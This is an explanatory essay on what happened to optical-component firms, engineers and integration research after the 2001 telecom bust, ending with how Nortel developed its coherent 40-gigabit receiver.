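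Engineers can keep working on a technology after their employer drops it. In 2011, the National Science Foundation gave Carnegie Mellon University about $625,000 to study whether this happened in photonics, the technology of producing and using light (National Science Foundation, 2011). A conference paper from the same year reported early evidence on inventors in optoelectronics, the field of devices that convert between electrical signals and light.

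The paper used US patents to compare each inventor's record before and after the bust. It used the number of patents as a proxy for knowledge and output, and the number of different assignees, the organizations that own the patents, as a proxy for moves between employers. Patent classes showed what each inventor worked on, and in particular whether they had earlier patents in integration, which puts several optical functions on one chip. The researchers measured career length as the time between an inventor's first and last optoelectronics patents before the bust, with an allowance for gaps.

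They used two kinds of regression, a method for estimating how an outcome varies with several characteristics at once. A logit model suits a yes-or-no outcome, in this case whether the inventor kept patenting in optoelectronics. In simplified form it looks like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁G + b₂I + b₃L

Here p is the probability that the inventor continues, G and I are the numbers of earlier general and integration patents, and L is career length. The researchers also included interactions, so that an extra patent could matter more or less depending on, for example, career length. They modeled the quantity of output after the bust with ordinary least squares, which fits a straight-line relationship.

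To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one more integration patent multiplied an inventor's odds of continuing by 1.3 and one more general patent multiplied them by 1.1. An inventor with a 50% chance of continuing would then have a 57% chance with the extra integration patent and 52% with the extra general one.

The results went in that direction. Inventors with more patents and longer careers were more likely to continue, and those with many integration patents were more likely to continue than those with many general ones. Changing employers was associated with higher output among integration inventors who stayed in integration, but with lower output among general inventors who stayed in optoelectronics.

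This suggests that integration specialists took their knowledge to places that could use it, which gives some support to the idea that a new technology can advance in a downturn. But it doesn't show that moving made them more productive. Companies may have recruited the best integration specialists, while many general inventors took whatever work they could find after losing their jobs. The results on output also leave out everyone who stopped patenting.

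When moves are counted by patent assignee, someone who files ten patents has more chances to appear under two employers than someone who files two, so moving and output will tend to rise together even if neither affects the other. The negative result for general inventors is more striking because it runs against this bias. Unless the researchers corrected for takeovers, an SDL engineer whose patents belonged to JDS Uniphase after the merger could also look like someone who had changed jobs.

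Patents also leave out much of the knowledge that goes into making components. A process engineer who finds out why half the lasers in a batch fail may keep the answer secret or never write it up. Haller (2022), in *Economic Crises, the Mobility of Displaced Inventors, and Regional Resilience*, a study of inventors who left struggling US firms, acknowledges that not all workers patent their ideas. An inventor who disappears from the records may have retired, become a manager or joined a company that files few patents.

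A company's patent count is no better as a measure of its current research. JDS Uniphase held 794 US patents in June 2002 and more than 1,000 in June 2005, although it lost 57% of its research staff in between. Patents take years to be granted and last much longer than most jobs, and the company was still buying other firms.

Skilled workers had moved from Asia to the United States and Europe during the boom, and Tandon expected many of them to go home. The field would keep their skills even though the laboratories they left would lose them.

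### Evidence from French workers' pay

Pay is another way to judge what became of people's skills. *The Long-Term Consequences of the Tech Bubble on Skilled Workers’ Earnings* (Hombert and Matray, 2019) uses French payroll records to follow skilled people who took their first full-time job between 1998 and 2001, at age 30 or younger. The share of such entrants who started in information and communication technology (ICT) rose from 17.5% to 31% during the boom, then fell to 19%.

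Hombert and Matray compared these ICT workers with similar people who entered skilled jobs in other sectors in the same years, and so in the same general economy. The ICT workers began with 5% higher pay, but had lost this advantage by 2003 and were earning 6% less by 2015. Over about fifteen years they earned 4% less in total, a difference of around €18,000.

The boom may have drawn weaker candidates into ICT, or the whole sector may have paid badly after the bust. Hombert and Matray tested both explanations by looking at people who started before and after the boom.

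| Started work | Starting pay in ICT compared with other sectors | Later pay in ICT compared with other sectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–96 | Similar or slightly higher | 6% lower |
| 1998–2001 | 5% higher | 6% lower |
| 2003–05 | Slightly lower | Caught up over time |

An influx of weak candidates is unlikely to explain why people who joined ICT during the boom fell behind in pay. Those who joined in 1994–96, before the boom started, ended up just as far behind. Pay growth was also lower across the whole range of workers, whereas weak candidates should have lowered it mainly at the bottom. People who joined in 2003–05 caught up, so the sector was not holding everyone's pay down.

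Hombert and Matray think the most likely cause is that skills from the boom quickly became outdated. Engineers fell behind but managers didn't, and the gap was larger for people who had started at firms with a high proportion of engineers. Job loss explained almost none of the relative decline, nearly all of which happened while people stayed in the same job. They were no less likely than others to be promoted.

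This is indirect evidence about optical components. ICT is a far broader category, and an average across the whole sector could easily hide what happened to laser designers. The study measures pay rather than skills, and it omits people for as long as they were abroad or unemployed. It also covers people at the start of their careers, while older engineers probably held much of the hard-won knowledge about how to make working lasers.

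Hombert and Matray favor the explanation that young engineers fell behind because technology moved on so quickly that what they knew lost its value. This also differs from the usual worry about a bust, which is that valuable knowledge disappears when experienced people leave. If the same was true of optics, a laboratory that let its engineers go in 2002 and hired new ones in 2007 may have lost less useful knowledge than the size of its layoffs suggests.

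## Mergers, offshore manufacturing and integrated optical chips

At the end of 2000, Nortel's component division was shipping $1.1–1.2 billion of parts a quarter. Two years later, shipments had fallen 98%, to about $25 million a quarter, and Nortel sold the division to Bookham Technology, a British firm that had recently been a small laboratory in Oxfordshire. Bookham's head, Giorgio Anania, said in *Bookham fuels growth through targeted acquisitions* (Graydon, 2003) that Nortel and another system maker, Marconi, were losing so much cash that they sold their component divisions for very little.

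Bookham had planned to print hundreds of optical functions on a silicon chip, and had raised money for this at the peak of the boom. After the crash, Anania expected the market and Bookham's share of it each to be a tenth of what the company had planned for, which would leave it with 1% of the planned sales. Demand for such integrated chips now looked many years away. Bookham dropped its own technology and spent more than $350 million buying five companies whose products or designers it wanted.

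### Why system makers sold their component divisions

During the boom, a system maker with its own component division had a reliable supplier when parts ran short. But Lightwave's *The three kings of optical components* (2006) describes two drawbacks. The parent sometimes had to pay its division more than the market price to keep it in business. Rival system makers also hesitated to buy from the division because they feared it would tell its parent about their designs. Once parts were cheap and plentiful, system makers had little reason to accept these drawbacks.

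Avanex, a small Californian company, bought Alcatel Optronics and part of Corning's photonics business in 2003. Lightwave's *Newly formed mega-companies face scrutiny among analysts* puts the combined price at about $63.5 million, less than half of Alcatel Optronics' sales alone in one quarter two years earlier. The deal also gave Avanex a customer, through a three-year supply agreement with Alcatel's optical networking division.

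These sales separated the people who designed components from those who designed systems around them. Michel Belanger, a technical adviser at Nortel, said in *Optical integration moves back onto the agenda* (Rubenstein, 2006) that this made it harder to work out how integrated chips could improve a system. Nortel found it difficult to predict what component makers were doing, and the component makers had to guess what Nortel's systems would need.

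### Where the companies ended up

Bookham and Avanex merged in April 2009 to form Oclaro, according to *Bookham plus Avanex equals Oclaro* (2009). Oclaro later became part of Lumentum, which had taken over JDS Uniphase's component business when that company split in two. Hardy's *Shrink resistance* describes how Finisar became the largest component maker by buying a rival, Optium. Finisar is now part of Coherent.

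| Business in the early 2000s | Later owners | Owner in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Component divisions of Nortel and Marconi | Bookham, then Oclaro (2009) | Lumentum (since 2018) |
| Alcatel Optronics and part of Corning's photonics business | Avanex (2003), then Oclaro (2009) | Lumentum (since 2018) |
| JDS Uniphase's components, including those from SDL and E-TEK | JDS Uniphase | Lumentum (since 2015) |
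| Finisar and Optium | Finisar, then II-VI (2019) | Coherent (II-VI's name since 2022) |

Lumentum may soon be acquired too. In November 2026 the chip designer Marvell agreed to buy it for $115 billion in shares, according to Optics & Photonics News' *Marvell Makes US$115 Billion Bet on Lumentum and AI Optics* (2026). The companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2028 if shareholders and regulators approve. Marvell wants its own supply of lasers made from the semiconductor indium phosphide. These lasers are among the scarcest parts in AI data-center networks, according to Hsiao's *Marvell pays up for Lumentum, 33 times forward earnings, to match Broadcom* (2026).

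Even at that price, Lumentum is worth less than JDS Uniphase was at its peak in 2000, before adjusting for inflation. But according to Semiconductor Today's *Marvell to acquire Lumentum for $115bn, expanding total addressable market to $550bn*, Lumentum's quarterly sales have passed $1 billion. That is slightly more than JDS Uniphase sold in its best quarter of the boom.

### Too many suppliers for a small market

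Mergers took many years to concentrate the industry this much, and in the meantime small production runs kept costs high. A laser factory needs much the same clean rooms, machines and engineers to make 5,000 devices a year as to make 30,000. *Electronics-photonics must converge* (2005) describes a four-year MIT study that found component makers reached economies of scale only when they made tens or hundreds of thousands of units. Few could sell that many of one part, because many suppliers shared the market and customers wanted a wide range of specifications.

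Fuchs and Kirchain give figures for one product, a laser and modulator for 10-gigabit telecom links. In 2001, the market for it was about 30,000 units a year. In their model, raising output of an integrated version from 10,000 to 30,000 units a year cuts the cost of each unit by 15%, but going on to 50,000 cuts it by only another 2%. One efficient plant could therefore supply the whole market. In 2008, the largest component maker held 12% of the market across all products. A company with that share of the 2001 market for this product would have made only about 3,600 units a year.

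The MIT study advised companies either to merge on a large scale or to hand manufacturing to contractors. Tom Hausken of the research firm Strategies Unlimited doubted that mergers would help much. In *Is consolidation the answer?* (2006), he points out that even a small manufacturer could make enough chips for the whole industry, which consisted of many small niches. Merging a laser maker with a filter maker doesn't increase the output of either product.

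The merger of Bookham and Avanex into Oclaro, for example, left the industry with one fewer supplier but would not make any factory busier. According to *Consolidation, Part 2* (2009), the two companies had few overlapping products. Oclaro's managers planned to keep Bookham's chip factories and its plant in Shenzhen, China, and to continue using Avanex's contract manufacturer, Fabrinet.

Mergers could still help suppliers bargain. Carriers and system makers were merging, and Compound Semiconductor's *Innovation depends on consolidation* warned that fewer, more powerful customers would weaken component makers that didn't merge too. This is a reasonable argument for merging, but it has more to do with suppliers' share of the profit on a laser than with the cost of making one.

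Lower prices were unlikely to enlarge the telecom market either. Hausken challenged anyone to name a telecom application that the price of optical components was preventing. Digging trenches, writing software and finding customers for new services were larger obstacles. Links between computer chips were a much bigger market, but the MIT study estimated that serving it would require prices 100 to 1,000 times lower.

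### Two ways to make a cheaper transmitter

Component makers had little hope of higher volume, so they had to make each unit more cheaply. Fuchs and Kirchain studied two ways to do this. A company could keep assembling its products from separately made optical parts, known as a discrete design, and move production to a country with lower wages. Or it could stay at home and put the parts on one chip, known as monolithic integration, so that workers had fewer pieces to align, package and test.

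Twenty-three companies took part, including 16 component makers that together held more than half the market in 2005. The researchers carried out over 100 interviews, toured factories and collected bills of materials, equipment costs and operating records. Their data on chip-making came from three device manufacturers, three companies that used the devices and four makers of production equipment. Their data on assembly came from six firms, all of which were already assembling products in East Asia or moving there.

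The main comparison was between two indium phosphide versions of the 10-gigabit device. The discrete version had a separate laser and modulator in one package, while the integrated version had both on a single chip. The integrated chip was smaller and perhaps more reliable, but telecom customers did not yet need those advantages, so the two versions competed mainly on price.

Fuchs and Kirchain calculated costs with a process-based model, which follows a product through each manufacturing step instead of relying on a company's accounts. In simplified form:

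unit cost = (materials + labor + energy + equipment + tooling + buildings + overhead) ÷ good units

Yield has a large effect on the cost of each working device because the working devices have to cover the cost of the failures. If Y₁, Y₂, …, Yₙ are the shares of devices that survive each step, the overall yield is Y₁ × Y₂ × … × Yₙ. *Design for Location*, Fuchs and Kirchain's later summary of the work, mentions more than 150 steps for each design. If 97.5% of devices survived each of 150 steps, only about 2.2% would work at the end.

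The model used these assumptions about each location. "Developing East Asia" means mainland China, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand.

| Assumption | United States | Developing East Asia |
|---|---|---|
| Working days per year | 240 | 360 |
| Shifts | Three of 8 hours | Two of 12 hours |
| Skilled wage, with benefits | $15 an hour | $2.60 an hour |
| Discount rate | 10% | 16% |
| Unpaid breaks | 1 hour a day | 1.5 hours a day |
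| Paid breaks | 1.2 hours a day | 1.8 hours a day |

The $2.60 wage is an average that conceals a wide range, from about $0.57 in mainland China to $4.51 in Taiwan. The discount rate is the yearly return that investors require on money tied up in buildings and machines, so a higher rate makes a factory more expensive. The model spreads the price of a machine, I, over s years at discount rate d:

yearly cost = I × d(1 + d)ˢ ÷ ((1 + d)ˢ − 1)

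A $1 million machine that lasts ten years costs about $163,000 a year in the United States, at a 10% cost of capital, and $207,000 in East Asia, at 16%. But the East Asian factory can run it for 7,452 hours a year after breaks, compared with 5,232 in the United States. If both factories keep the machine fully busy and it never breaks down, the longer working year more than offsets the higher cost of capital. An hour on the machine then costs about $28 in East Asia and $31 in the United States.

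### The result at 30,000 units a year

At this volume, the integrated design saved $92 a unit, or 14%, when both designs were made in the United States. If the 14% is relative to the discrete design, that design cost about $657 a unit (92 ÷ 0.14) and the integrated one about $565. Moving production of the discrete design to East Asia saved $193 a unit, which would bring its cost to about $464.

| Design | Made in the United States | Made in developing East Asia |
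|---|---|---|
| Discrete | About $657 | About $464 |
| Integrated | About $565 | About $381, if it could be made there |

These unit costs could be off by about $25 because the paper rounds the saving to 14%. A rough check using the paper's other figures gives $575 for the American integrated design. Rounding doesn't affect the most important difference, which is that making discrete components offshore cost $101 less per unit ($193 − $92) than making integrated ones in the United States.

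The discrete design contained about $155 of American labor, so paying $2.60 an hour instead of $15 would save about $130 of the $193 gap. The rest must come mostly from using factories and machines for more of the year.

Integration saved money because it left fewer parts to assemble and test, which is where most of the cost lies. Only 2.3% of the integrated devices worked, compared with 3.9% of the separate lasers and 7.9% of the separate modulators, but the factory loses little from this lower yield. A discrete unit needs both a good laser and a good modulator, so the factory has to start about 26 lasers and 13 modulators, or 39 devices in all, to make one. To get one good integrated device, it has to start about 43.

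Better yields could still have made integration in the United States competitive. Fuchs and Kirchain calculated that raising the overall yield from 2.3% to 3.3% would make the integrated design cheaper than the offshore discrete one at every volume. In the 150-step example, this means losing about 2.25% of devices at each step instead of 2.5%. The change at each step is small, but engineers would have to make it throughout the process, and a new design typically replaced a product after only three years.

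The researchers also considered adding a third part to the chip, an isolator, which stops reflected light from disturbing the laser. They generously assumed that integrating it would cost nothing. At 100,000 units a year, a company using separate isolators in East Asia could still have lower costs if buying materials locally made them 35% cheaper. Two people at different firms thought a saving of that size was reasonable.

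### Why firms could not easily do both

In the results, making the integrated design in East Asia is cheapest, at about $381. Integration would save $83 there, compared with $92 in the United States, so lower wages did little to reduce its benefit. The difficulty was that companies did not think they could make the integrated chips in East Asia.

With yields this low, an American factory could go days without producing a good device. Many faults showed up only when workers tested the finished product, long after the step that caused them. Design, production and test engineers had to visit the line several times a day to work out what had gone wrong. Production engineers expected yields to fall further in East Asia, and expected output to stop altogether if no engineers were nearby to deal with emergencies.

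Assembly was also hard to move, because workers aligned lasers with lenses partly by hand. One company sent a whole team of American workers to its new Asian factory for two weeks to teach their methods, but this didn't work. Other companies had more success moving simpler products. One of them took six months to requalify a product after moving it, but eventually matched or improved on the American yield at every assembly step.

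Making integrated devices at home and discrete ones abroad would have left a company with two half-empty plants and higher costs, because 30,000 units a year was enough for only one efficient plant. Car-body makers don't have this problem because their market is large enough to support several regional plants, according to Carnegie Mellon University's account of the research. Seven of the eight component makers with headquarters in the United States moved manufacturing offshore and made the discrete design there.

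### How much weight the model can bear

The model's main weakness is its estimate of the cost of making chips in East Asia. All three device manufacturers that provided chip-making data had factories in the United States or Europe, so Fuchs and Kirchain had to estimate East Asian costs from differences seen in assembly plants, where the work is quite different. They also assumed that yields would be the same in both places, even though some firms had lower assembly yields in East Asia and all had longer equipment breakdowns there.

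The $193 saving is therefore an informed guess, but integration at home would be the cheaper choice only if that guess were more than twice the true saving.

The move offshore was also less complete than the model's comparison suggests. When Fuchs and Kirchain were writing, nearly all American and European firms still made their chips at home and moved only the assembly. Many combined these chips with cheap Asian assembly, which the main comparison doesn't cover. Gopalakrishnan (2012), in *Opportunities and Trends in Optoelectronic Manufacturing*, similarly finds that most of the lost photonics manufacturing jobs were in packaging and assembly.

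Sales figures are another reason for doubt. The market analyst Vladimir Kozlov told Rubenstein in 2006 that chips combining a laser and a modulator were selling in the hundreds of thousands a year. His figure probably covers more kinds of device than the one in the model, but these chips were the simplest form of integration and were clearly selling well. The obstacles that Fuchs and Kirchain describe seem to have mattered more for complicated chips, which had even lower yields and few customers. Robert Hartman of the laser maker CyOptics said that his company had finished developing a more elaborate tunable laser chip, but that customers would pay at most 10% more for it than for an ordinary laser.

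### What happened to integration research

If offshoring made integration less attractive, companies that moved production offshore should have filed fewer integration patents. Yang, Nugent and Fuchs (2016) tested this in *Gains from others' losses* with the 28 leading American makers of optical components for telecom and the inventors who patented at those companies. Offshoring was associated with less patenting in integration and more patenting of every other kind. Cuts to research budgets alone are an unlikely explanation, because they would probably have reduced both.

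Most of the inventors left for firms outside the industry and stopped working on integration. But an important minority of the integration inventors at offshoring firms went to one company that had kept its manufacturing in the United States, and that company later dominated the field. This fits the earlier evidence that integration specialists who changed employers and stayed in the field were more productive. It also means much of the surviving expertise depended on one company staying in business.

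The study found an association, which doesn't prove that offshoring caused the change. The bust might have led a company short of money to move its factory and give up long-term research at about the same time. Bookham abandoned its integrated silicon chips before it acquired an assembly plant in China, so offshoring can't have been the reason. Companies that had already lost interest in integration had less reason to keep production near their engineers.

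*Does Offshoring Production Reduce Innovation?* provides better evidence about causation, though from a different industry. In November 2001 Taiwan lifted its ban on making 122 high-tech products, such as laptops and mobile phones, in mainland China. The study compared patents related to these products with patents related to products that were still banned, often within the same company. Because the government decided which products became easier to offshore, the results are less likely to reflect a company's own loss of interest in a technology.

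Taiwanese firms patented less on the products they could now move offshore and more on products the new rules did not affect. The fall was almost entirely in patents on new products, with no significant change in patents on manufacturing processes. The pattern in American optics is similar, which makes a causal explanation there more believable. But the Taiwanese firms made many kinds of electronics and could turn to other products, while a specialist laser maker might not have had that choice.

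Fuchs and Kirchain feared that American firms would lose the ability to make advanced optical chips before the computer industry needed them. By 2012, Asia's manufacturing base was also attracting research and development, although some companies were planning to bring production back to the United States, according to Optics & Photonics News' *Global Trends in Optical Manufacturing*.

The ability to make the chips survived, however. Bookham and Avanex both moved production to cheaper countries, and their successor Lumentum now makes some of the most sought-after lasers for AI data centers. Coherent plans to quadruple wafer production at its indium phosphide factory in Texas, with up to $50 million from the US government, according to Evertiq's *Coherent receives $50 million CHIPS funding to expand InP fab in Texas* (2026). Even so, integrated optics might have arrived sooner if more companies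 had kept working on it after 2001.

### How Infinera kept integration going

Infinera, a California company founded in 2000, took the opposite approach to Bookham. It developed indium phosphide chips that carried ten channels of 10 gigabits per second each, and it built its own transmission system, the DTN, around them. Its founders bet that putting many channels on one chip would save much more than integrating the laser and modulator pair in Fuchs and Kirchain's model, because ten transmitters could share a single package.

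Rivals had good reason to doubt that it would work. If each channel on a chip had a 50% chance of working, fewer than one chip in a thousand would have all ten working. Even at 95% per channel, only 60% of chips would be good. Infinera's chief strategy officer, Dave Welch, told Rubenstein that the company made lasers and modulators much as everyone else did, but had its engineers design only what its manufacturing process could reliably produce. He claimed that yields were high. Welch was not a neutral source, but Infinera was selling systems based on these chips, which would have been difficult with yields of 2%.

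Infinera also benefited from making the whole system. Its electronics corrected errors and some of the dispersion in the fiber, so its optical parts didn't have to be as good. It could accept a less perfect laser if a cheap circuit made up for the difference, while a company that sold only lasers had to meet its customers' specifications. Nortel found this kind of joint design harder after it sold its component division.

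The chips also let carriers convert signals between light and electricity at more sites along a route. Infinera made this conversion cheap enough by putting much of the equipment for it on a pair of chips, one for sending and one for receiving. One carrier told Rubenstein that the DTN cost about 30% less than equivalent systems.

Alcatel's Emmanuel Desurvire objected that carriers preferred to add capacity only as they needed it. If a block of ten channels costs 30% less than ten separate ones, it costs as much as seven, so a carrier that expects to use three for the next few years would do better to buy three separate channels. He also pointed out that when one separate channel fails, a technician can replace it without interrupting the others. These were strong objections in a glut, when few routes needed ten new channels at once. Infinera's answer was to make the block cheap enough that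 carriers would buy it before they needed all ten channels.

By 2006 Infinera had also shown a laboratory chip with 40 channels of 40 gigabits per second, or 1.6 terabits per second in total, though it did not expect to sell it for several years. Most people Rubenstein spoke to still doubted that monolithic integration would speed up over the next five years. Infinera nevertheless kept manufacturing in the United States. Compound Semiconductor's *Infinera to comply with 'Buy America' requirements* describes it making chips in California and packaging and testing them in Pennsylvania, long after most of its competitors had moved assembly abroad. Nokia, which already owned Alcatel-Lucent, bought Infinera in 2025.

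Infinera is very likely the onshore company that attracted integration inventors in the 2016 study. It was an American company that made its chips in the United States and became the best-known maker of large integrated optical chips. Fuchs and Kirchain also name it as a participant in their earlier research and describe it as a start-up with new integration technology. But Yang and colleagues refer only to "a single onshore firm" in their summary of the results, so identifying it as Infinera is an inference. Infinera also sold complete systems, which is unusual in a group of component makers.

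## Digital coherent transmission over fiber already in the ground

Nortel sold its component division in 2002 but kept the engineers in Ottawa who designed its transmission systems. During the boom, they had been trying to raise the speed of each wavelength from 10 to 40 gigabits per second by switching the light on and off four times as fast, which would have required carriers to build new lines. By 2008 the same group was selling a 40-gigabit system that worked on lines built for 10 gigabits, because a chip in the receiver corrected the distortion from the fiber.

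The fullest account of this work is Ciena (2018), published by the company that bought Nortel's optical business in 2010 and now sells the technology. The account relies mostly on the engineers' memories and sometimes describes Nortel's laboratory as if it had always belonged to Ciena. It is probably more reliable on what the team was thinking than on how far the team was ahead of its rivals.

### The plan to switch light faster

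In the fall of 1999, Nortel sent 80 gigabits per second on a single wavelength from a trade show in Geneva to Paris, 480 kilometers away. Dino DiPerna, a Nortel engineer who later moved to Ciena, recalled that the team could reach such speeds by brute force, but that doing so was "really, really painful."

The difficulty came from the symbol rate, the number of signal changes per second, which engineers measure in baud. A signal that is simply on or off carries one bit per symbol, so 40 gigabits per second takes 40 gigabaud. Raising the symbol rate makes chromatic dispersion worse in two ways. Shorter flashes contain a wider range of wavelengths and therefore spread faster, and each flash also has less time before the next one arrives. Together these give:

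distance before flashes overlap ∝ 1 ÷ (symbol rate)²

A typical fiber spreads light by about 17 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per kilometer for every nanometer of wavelength range, an effect called dispersion. A 10-gigabaud signal covers roughly 0.08 nanometers, so it spreads by 1.4 picoseconds per kilometer and fills its 100-picosecond slot after about 74 kilometers. A 40-gigabaud signal covers 0.32 nanometers and spreads by 5.4 picoseconds per kilometer, so it fills its 25-picosecond slot after 4.6 kilometers, a sixteenth of the distance. Carriers could cancel dispersion with coils of special fiber, but at 40 gigabaud the allowable error in matching each coil to the line was also a sixteenth as large.

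Polarization mode dispersion (PMD) was harder to cancel. The electric field of light in a fiber can vibrate in either of two directions at right angles, called polarizations. Both would travel at the same speed in a perfectly round fiber, but real fiber is slightly oval and under uneven stress, so one polarization arrives a little later and blurs the flash. The delay changes with temperature and movement, so a fixed coil can't remove it. It also grows with the square root of distance, so a signal that tolerates a quarter of the delay can travel only a sixteenth as far on a fiber where PMD is the main limit. PMD headed the list of problems engineers discussed at a 2001 conference, according to Lightwave's *A two-year wait for OC-768?* (2001).

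Ciena estimates that PMD and amplifier noise together cut the reach of a 40-gigabaud signal by at least 75%. If a 10-gigabaud signal can go 1,000 kilometers, it needs three regenerators on a 4,000-kilometer route. A 40-gigabaud signal with a reach of 250 kilometers needs 15. Better fiber and devices that continually adjust for dispersion would reduce that number, and Nortel's engineers believed that a carrier that paid for these would still have a lower cost per bit than at 10 gigabits.

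Nortel announced its 40-gigabit line in March 2001. It was designed for up to 160 wavelengths, though the first version would carry 104 over 1,200 kilometers, for a total of 4.16 terabits per second, according to the company's announcement in Light Reading's *Nortel Launches Next-Gen Net Solution* (2001). The head of Nortel's optical business called it "a bet on 40-gig." The bet made some sense, because Nortel had become the market leader by moving to 10 gigabits before its rivals. But the large carriers it depended on were already cutting their spending, according to Light Reading's *Nortel Pumps a Bigger, Faster Core* (2001).

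### What carriers would buy after 2001

By that summer, most of the industry had pushed back its 40-gigabit plans. The chip maker Vitesse had expected sales to take off in late 2001 but now expected that to happen in late 2003 or 2004, according to Light Reading's *40 Gbit/s Takes the Slow Lane*. Executives blamed the cost of dealing with dispersion and a lack of capital. The chief technologist of Williams, a carrier, didn't yet see a need for 40 gigabits on most of its network. Many carriers were still buying 2.5-gigabit equipment, which kept getting cheaper. Nortel's Michel Belanger disagreed with nearly everyone and told the same conference that carriers would buy a 40-gigabit system right away if one existed, because they would have fewer channels to manage.

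Kim Roberts, who led Nortel's work on coherent receivers, remembers 2001 as the year carriers changed how they judged equipment. Until then they looked only at total cost per bit. Afterward the initial cost mattered, and they couldn't find the cash for a new line even if it would save them money over five years.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a new 40-gigabit line costs $40 million upfront and covers a carrier's needs for five years. Adding 10-gigabit channels to an old line costs $12 million a year, or $60 million over the same period. A carrier that can borrow easily builds the new line. A carrier with only $15 million to spend this year has to add channels to the old one, although it will pay $20 million more over the five years. It also takes less risk, because if traffic grows less than expected, it can stop after two years, having spent $24 million.

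Roberts's explanation is about cash, but weak demand was probably just as important. A carrier with idle wavelengths had little use for faster ones, even if it could borrow the money.

Nortel's engineers argued about the 40-gigabit program for several months before giving it up. DiPerna says they realized they could no longer ask a customer to lay a new fiber network. They looked instead for a way to send more data, at much lower cost, over the fiber that carriers already had. The group brought in engineers from Nortel's microwave radio business, who knew digital communications well, to work with its specialists in optics and fast circuits. Nortel's other businesses supplied skills that a company making only lasers would have lacked, though they may not have protected its optical research budget.

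### The 2005 transmitter chip

The group's first product, a transmitter chip that Nortel unveiled in June 2005, still ran at 10 gigabits per second. It distorted the light in advance so that dispersion in the fiber would cancel the distortion. This required controlling the light's phase (how far the wave is through its cycle) as well as its brightness.

Dispersion lends itself to this treatment because it is so predictable. It shifts the phase of each frequency in the signal by an amount that depends on the distance, d, and the square of the frequency's offset, f, from the center of the channel:

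effect of the fiber: multiply by e^(iadf²)

correction by the chip: multiply by e^(−iadf²)

Here a is a constant that depends on the fiber. The two factors multiply to 1, so the flashes arrive in their original shape.

The chip could perform 6 trillion operations per second, according to *Quest for the Bit*, a Ciena presentation (Wilson, 2025). It replaced coils containing 1 to 20 kilometers of special fiber, which cost $3,000 to $10,000 each. A 1,600-kilometer route with an amplifier every 80 kilometers has 19 amplifier sites, so its coils would cost between $57,000 and $190,000. All the wavelengths on a fiber share these coils, but each wavelength needs its own chip, so with 40 wavelengths each chip replaces only about $1,400 to $4,800 worth of coils.

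The greater benefit was probably flexibility. Engineers had to choose the coils for a particular route, so rerouting a wavelength meant planning the line again. Nortel (2005) promised that the new transmitter would adjust itself to a new path and reach up to 2,000 kilometers. This suited carriers that wanted to get more out of networks they had already built.

Competitors said it would never work. The distorted light had high peaks of power, and intense light changes how the fiber behaves, which causes further distortion. Roberts told Gazettabyte that he needed several years to persuade people otherwise. By his account, the chip also led directly to the coherent receiver. The chip's converters turned numbers into voltages more than 21 billion times a second, and once the team knew it could build those, it realized it could build equally fast converters to turn voltages into numbers. Four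 people then sketched the rest of the receiver on a whiteboard and concluded that they could make it.

### How a coherent receiver works

An ordinary receiver measures only the brightness of the light. Two waves of equal brightness but different phase produce the same current, so the receiver loses the phase information needed to undo dispersion properly. A coherent receiver recovers both brightness and phase.

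It starts by mixing the incoming light with light from a laser of its own, tuned to nearly the same wavelength. The mathematics here follows Taylor (2014), in *Coherent Optical Detection and Signal Processing Method and System*, a patent, in simplified form. If S is the strength of the signal's electric field, L is that of the local laser and θ is the phase difference between them, one detector measures the power of the sum of the two fields and another measures the power of their difference:

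sum: S² + L² + 2SL cos θ

difference: S² + L² − 2SL cos θ

Subtracting the second from the first leaves 4SL cos θ. This result depends on the phase, and because L is large, it also magnifies a weak signal. But the cosine is the same for θ and −θ, so the receiver also mixes the signal with the local laser shifted by a quarter of a cycle. That gives 4SL sin θ, and the two results together determine the signal's strength and phase.

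The receiver does all this separately for each polarization, which produces four electrical signals. Each polarization can carry its own data. In Nortel's 40-gigabit system the transmitter set the phase of each one to any of four states, such as 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°. A choice among four states carries two bits. The arithmetic is then:

2 polarizations × 2 bits = 4 bits per symbol

40 gigabits per second ÷ 4 bits = 10 gigabaud

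The signal therefore carries four times as much data as an ordinary 10-gigabit signal but changes no faster, so it avoids the sixteenfold loss of tolerance to dispersion. In practice the rate is slightly higher because the system also sends error-correction bits. Wilson lists a symbol rate of 11.5 gigabaud, which would mean 46 gigabits per second in total.

Four analog-to-digital converters then turn the four electrical signals into numbers, measuring each signal about twice per symbol, or more than 20 billion times a second. From here on, the receiver corrects the signal by calculation. It removes chromatic dispersion with the same kind of inverse filter that the 2005 chip used.

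The chip also has to separate the polarizations. Fiber twists them at random, so each detected polarization is a mixture of the two that the transmitter sent. The chip separates them with four digital filters, which add or subtract the right amount of each, and it keeps updating the filters' settings. Because the filters account for timing, they also undo PMD and can follow it as it changes.

The chip must then allow for differences between the two lasers, whose frequencies never match exactly and whose phases drift. *Digital Coherent Receiver Technology for 100-Gb/s Optical Transport Systems* (Rasmussen, Hoshida and Nakashima, 2010) describes one way to measure the drift, which is to raise the signal to the fourth power and so multiply its phase by four. The states at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315° become 180°, 540°, 900° and 1,260°, which are all equivalent to 180° once full turns are subtracted.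 This removes the data and leaves only the drift, multiplied by four. The receiver averages the result over several symbols to reduce noise, divides the phase by four and rotates the signal back by that amount.

Phase drift is less of a problem at high symbol rates because the lasers have less time to drift between symbols. With lasers like those Rasmussen and colleagues used, the typical drift from one symbol to the next works out to about 5° at half a gigabaud and about 1° at 10 gigabaud.

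Finally, the receiver decides which of the four states each symbol was in and uses the extra bits to correct its mistakes. According to *Phase estimation receiver for full-field detection* (McCarthy, 2009), such error-correcting codes can reduce an error rate of one bit in 100 to one in 10¹⁶. On a 40-gigabit-per-second link, that would reduce errors from 400 million a second to about one every three days.

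### From the converter test to the sale to Ciena

The analog-to-digital converters were the riskiest part. In 2006 fast converters were expensive, used a lot of power and came in their own packages, and Nortel needed to fit four of them in one corner of a chip about 15 millimeters square. Peter Schvan's team built a test version that year, and it worked in the full 40-gigabit system. DiPerna says this was when many customers began to believe in the idea. The final chip combined the converters with the digital circuits and worked on the first attempt, and Schvan recalls that the team couldn't afford another.

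Other engineers took longer to convince. A leading European conference rejected Nortel's paper on the receiver before the journal *Optics Express* published it in January 2008.

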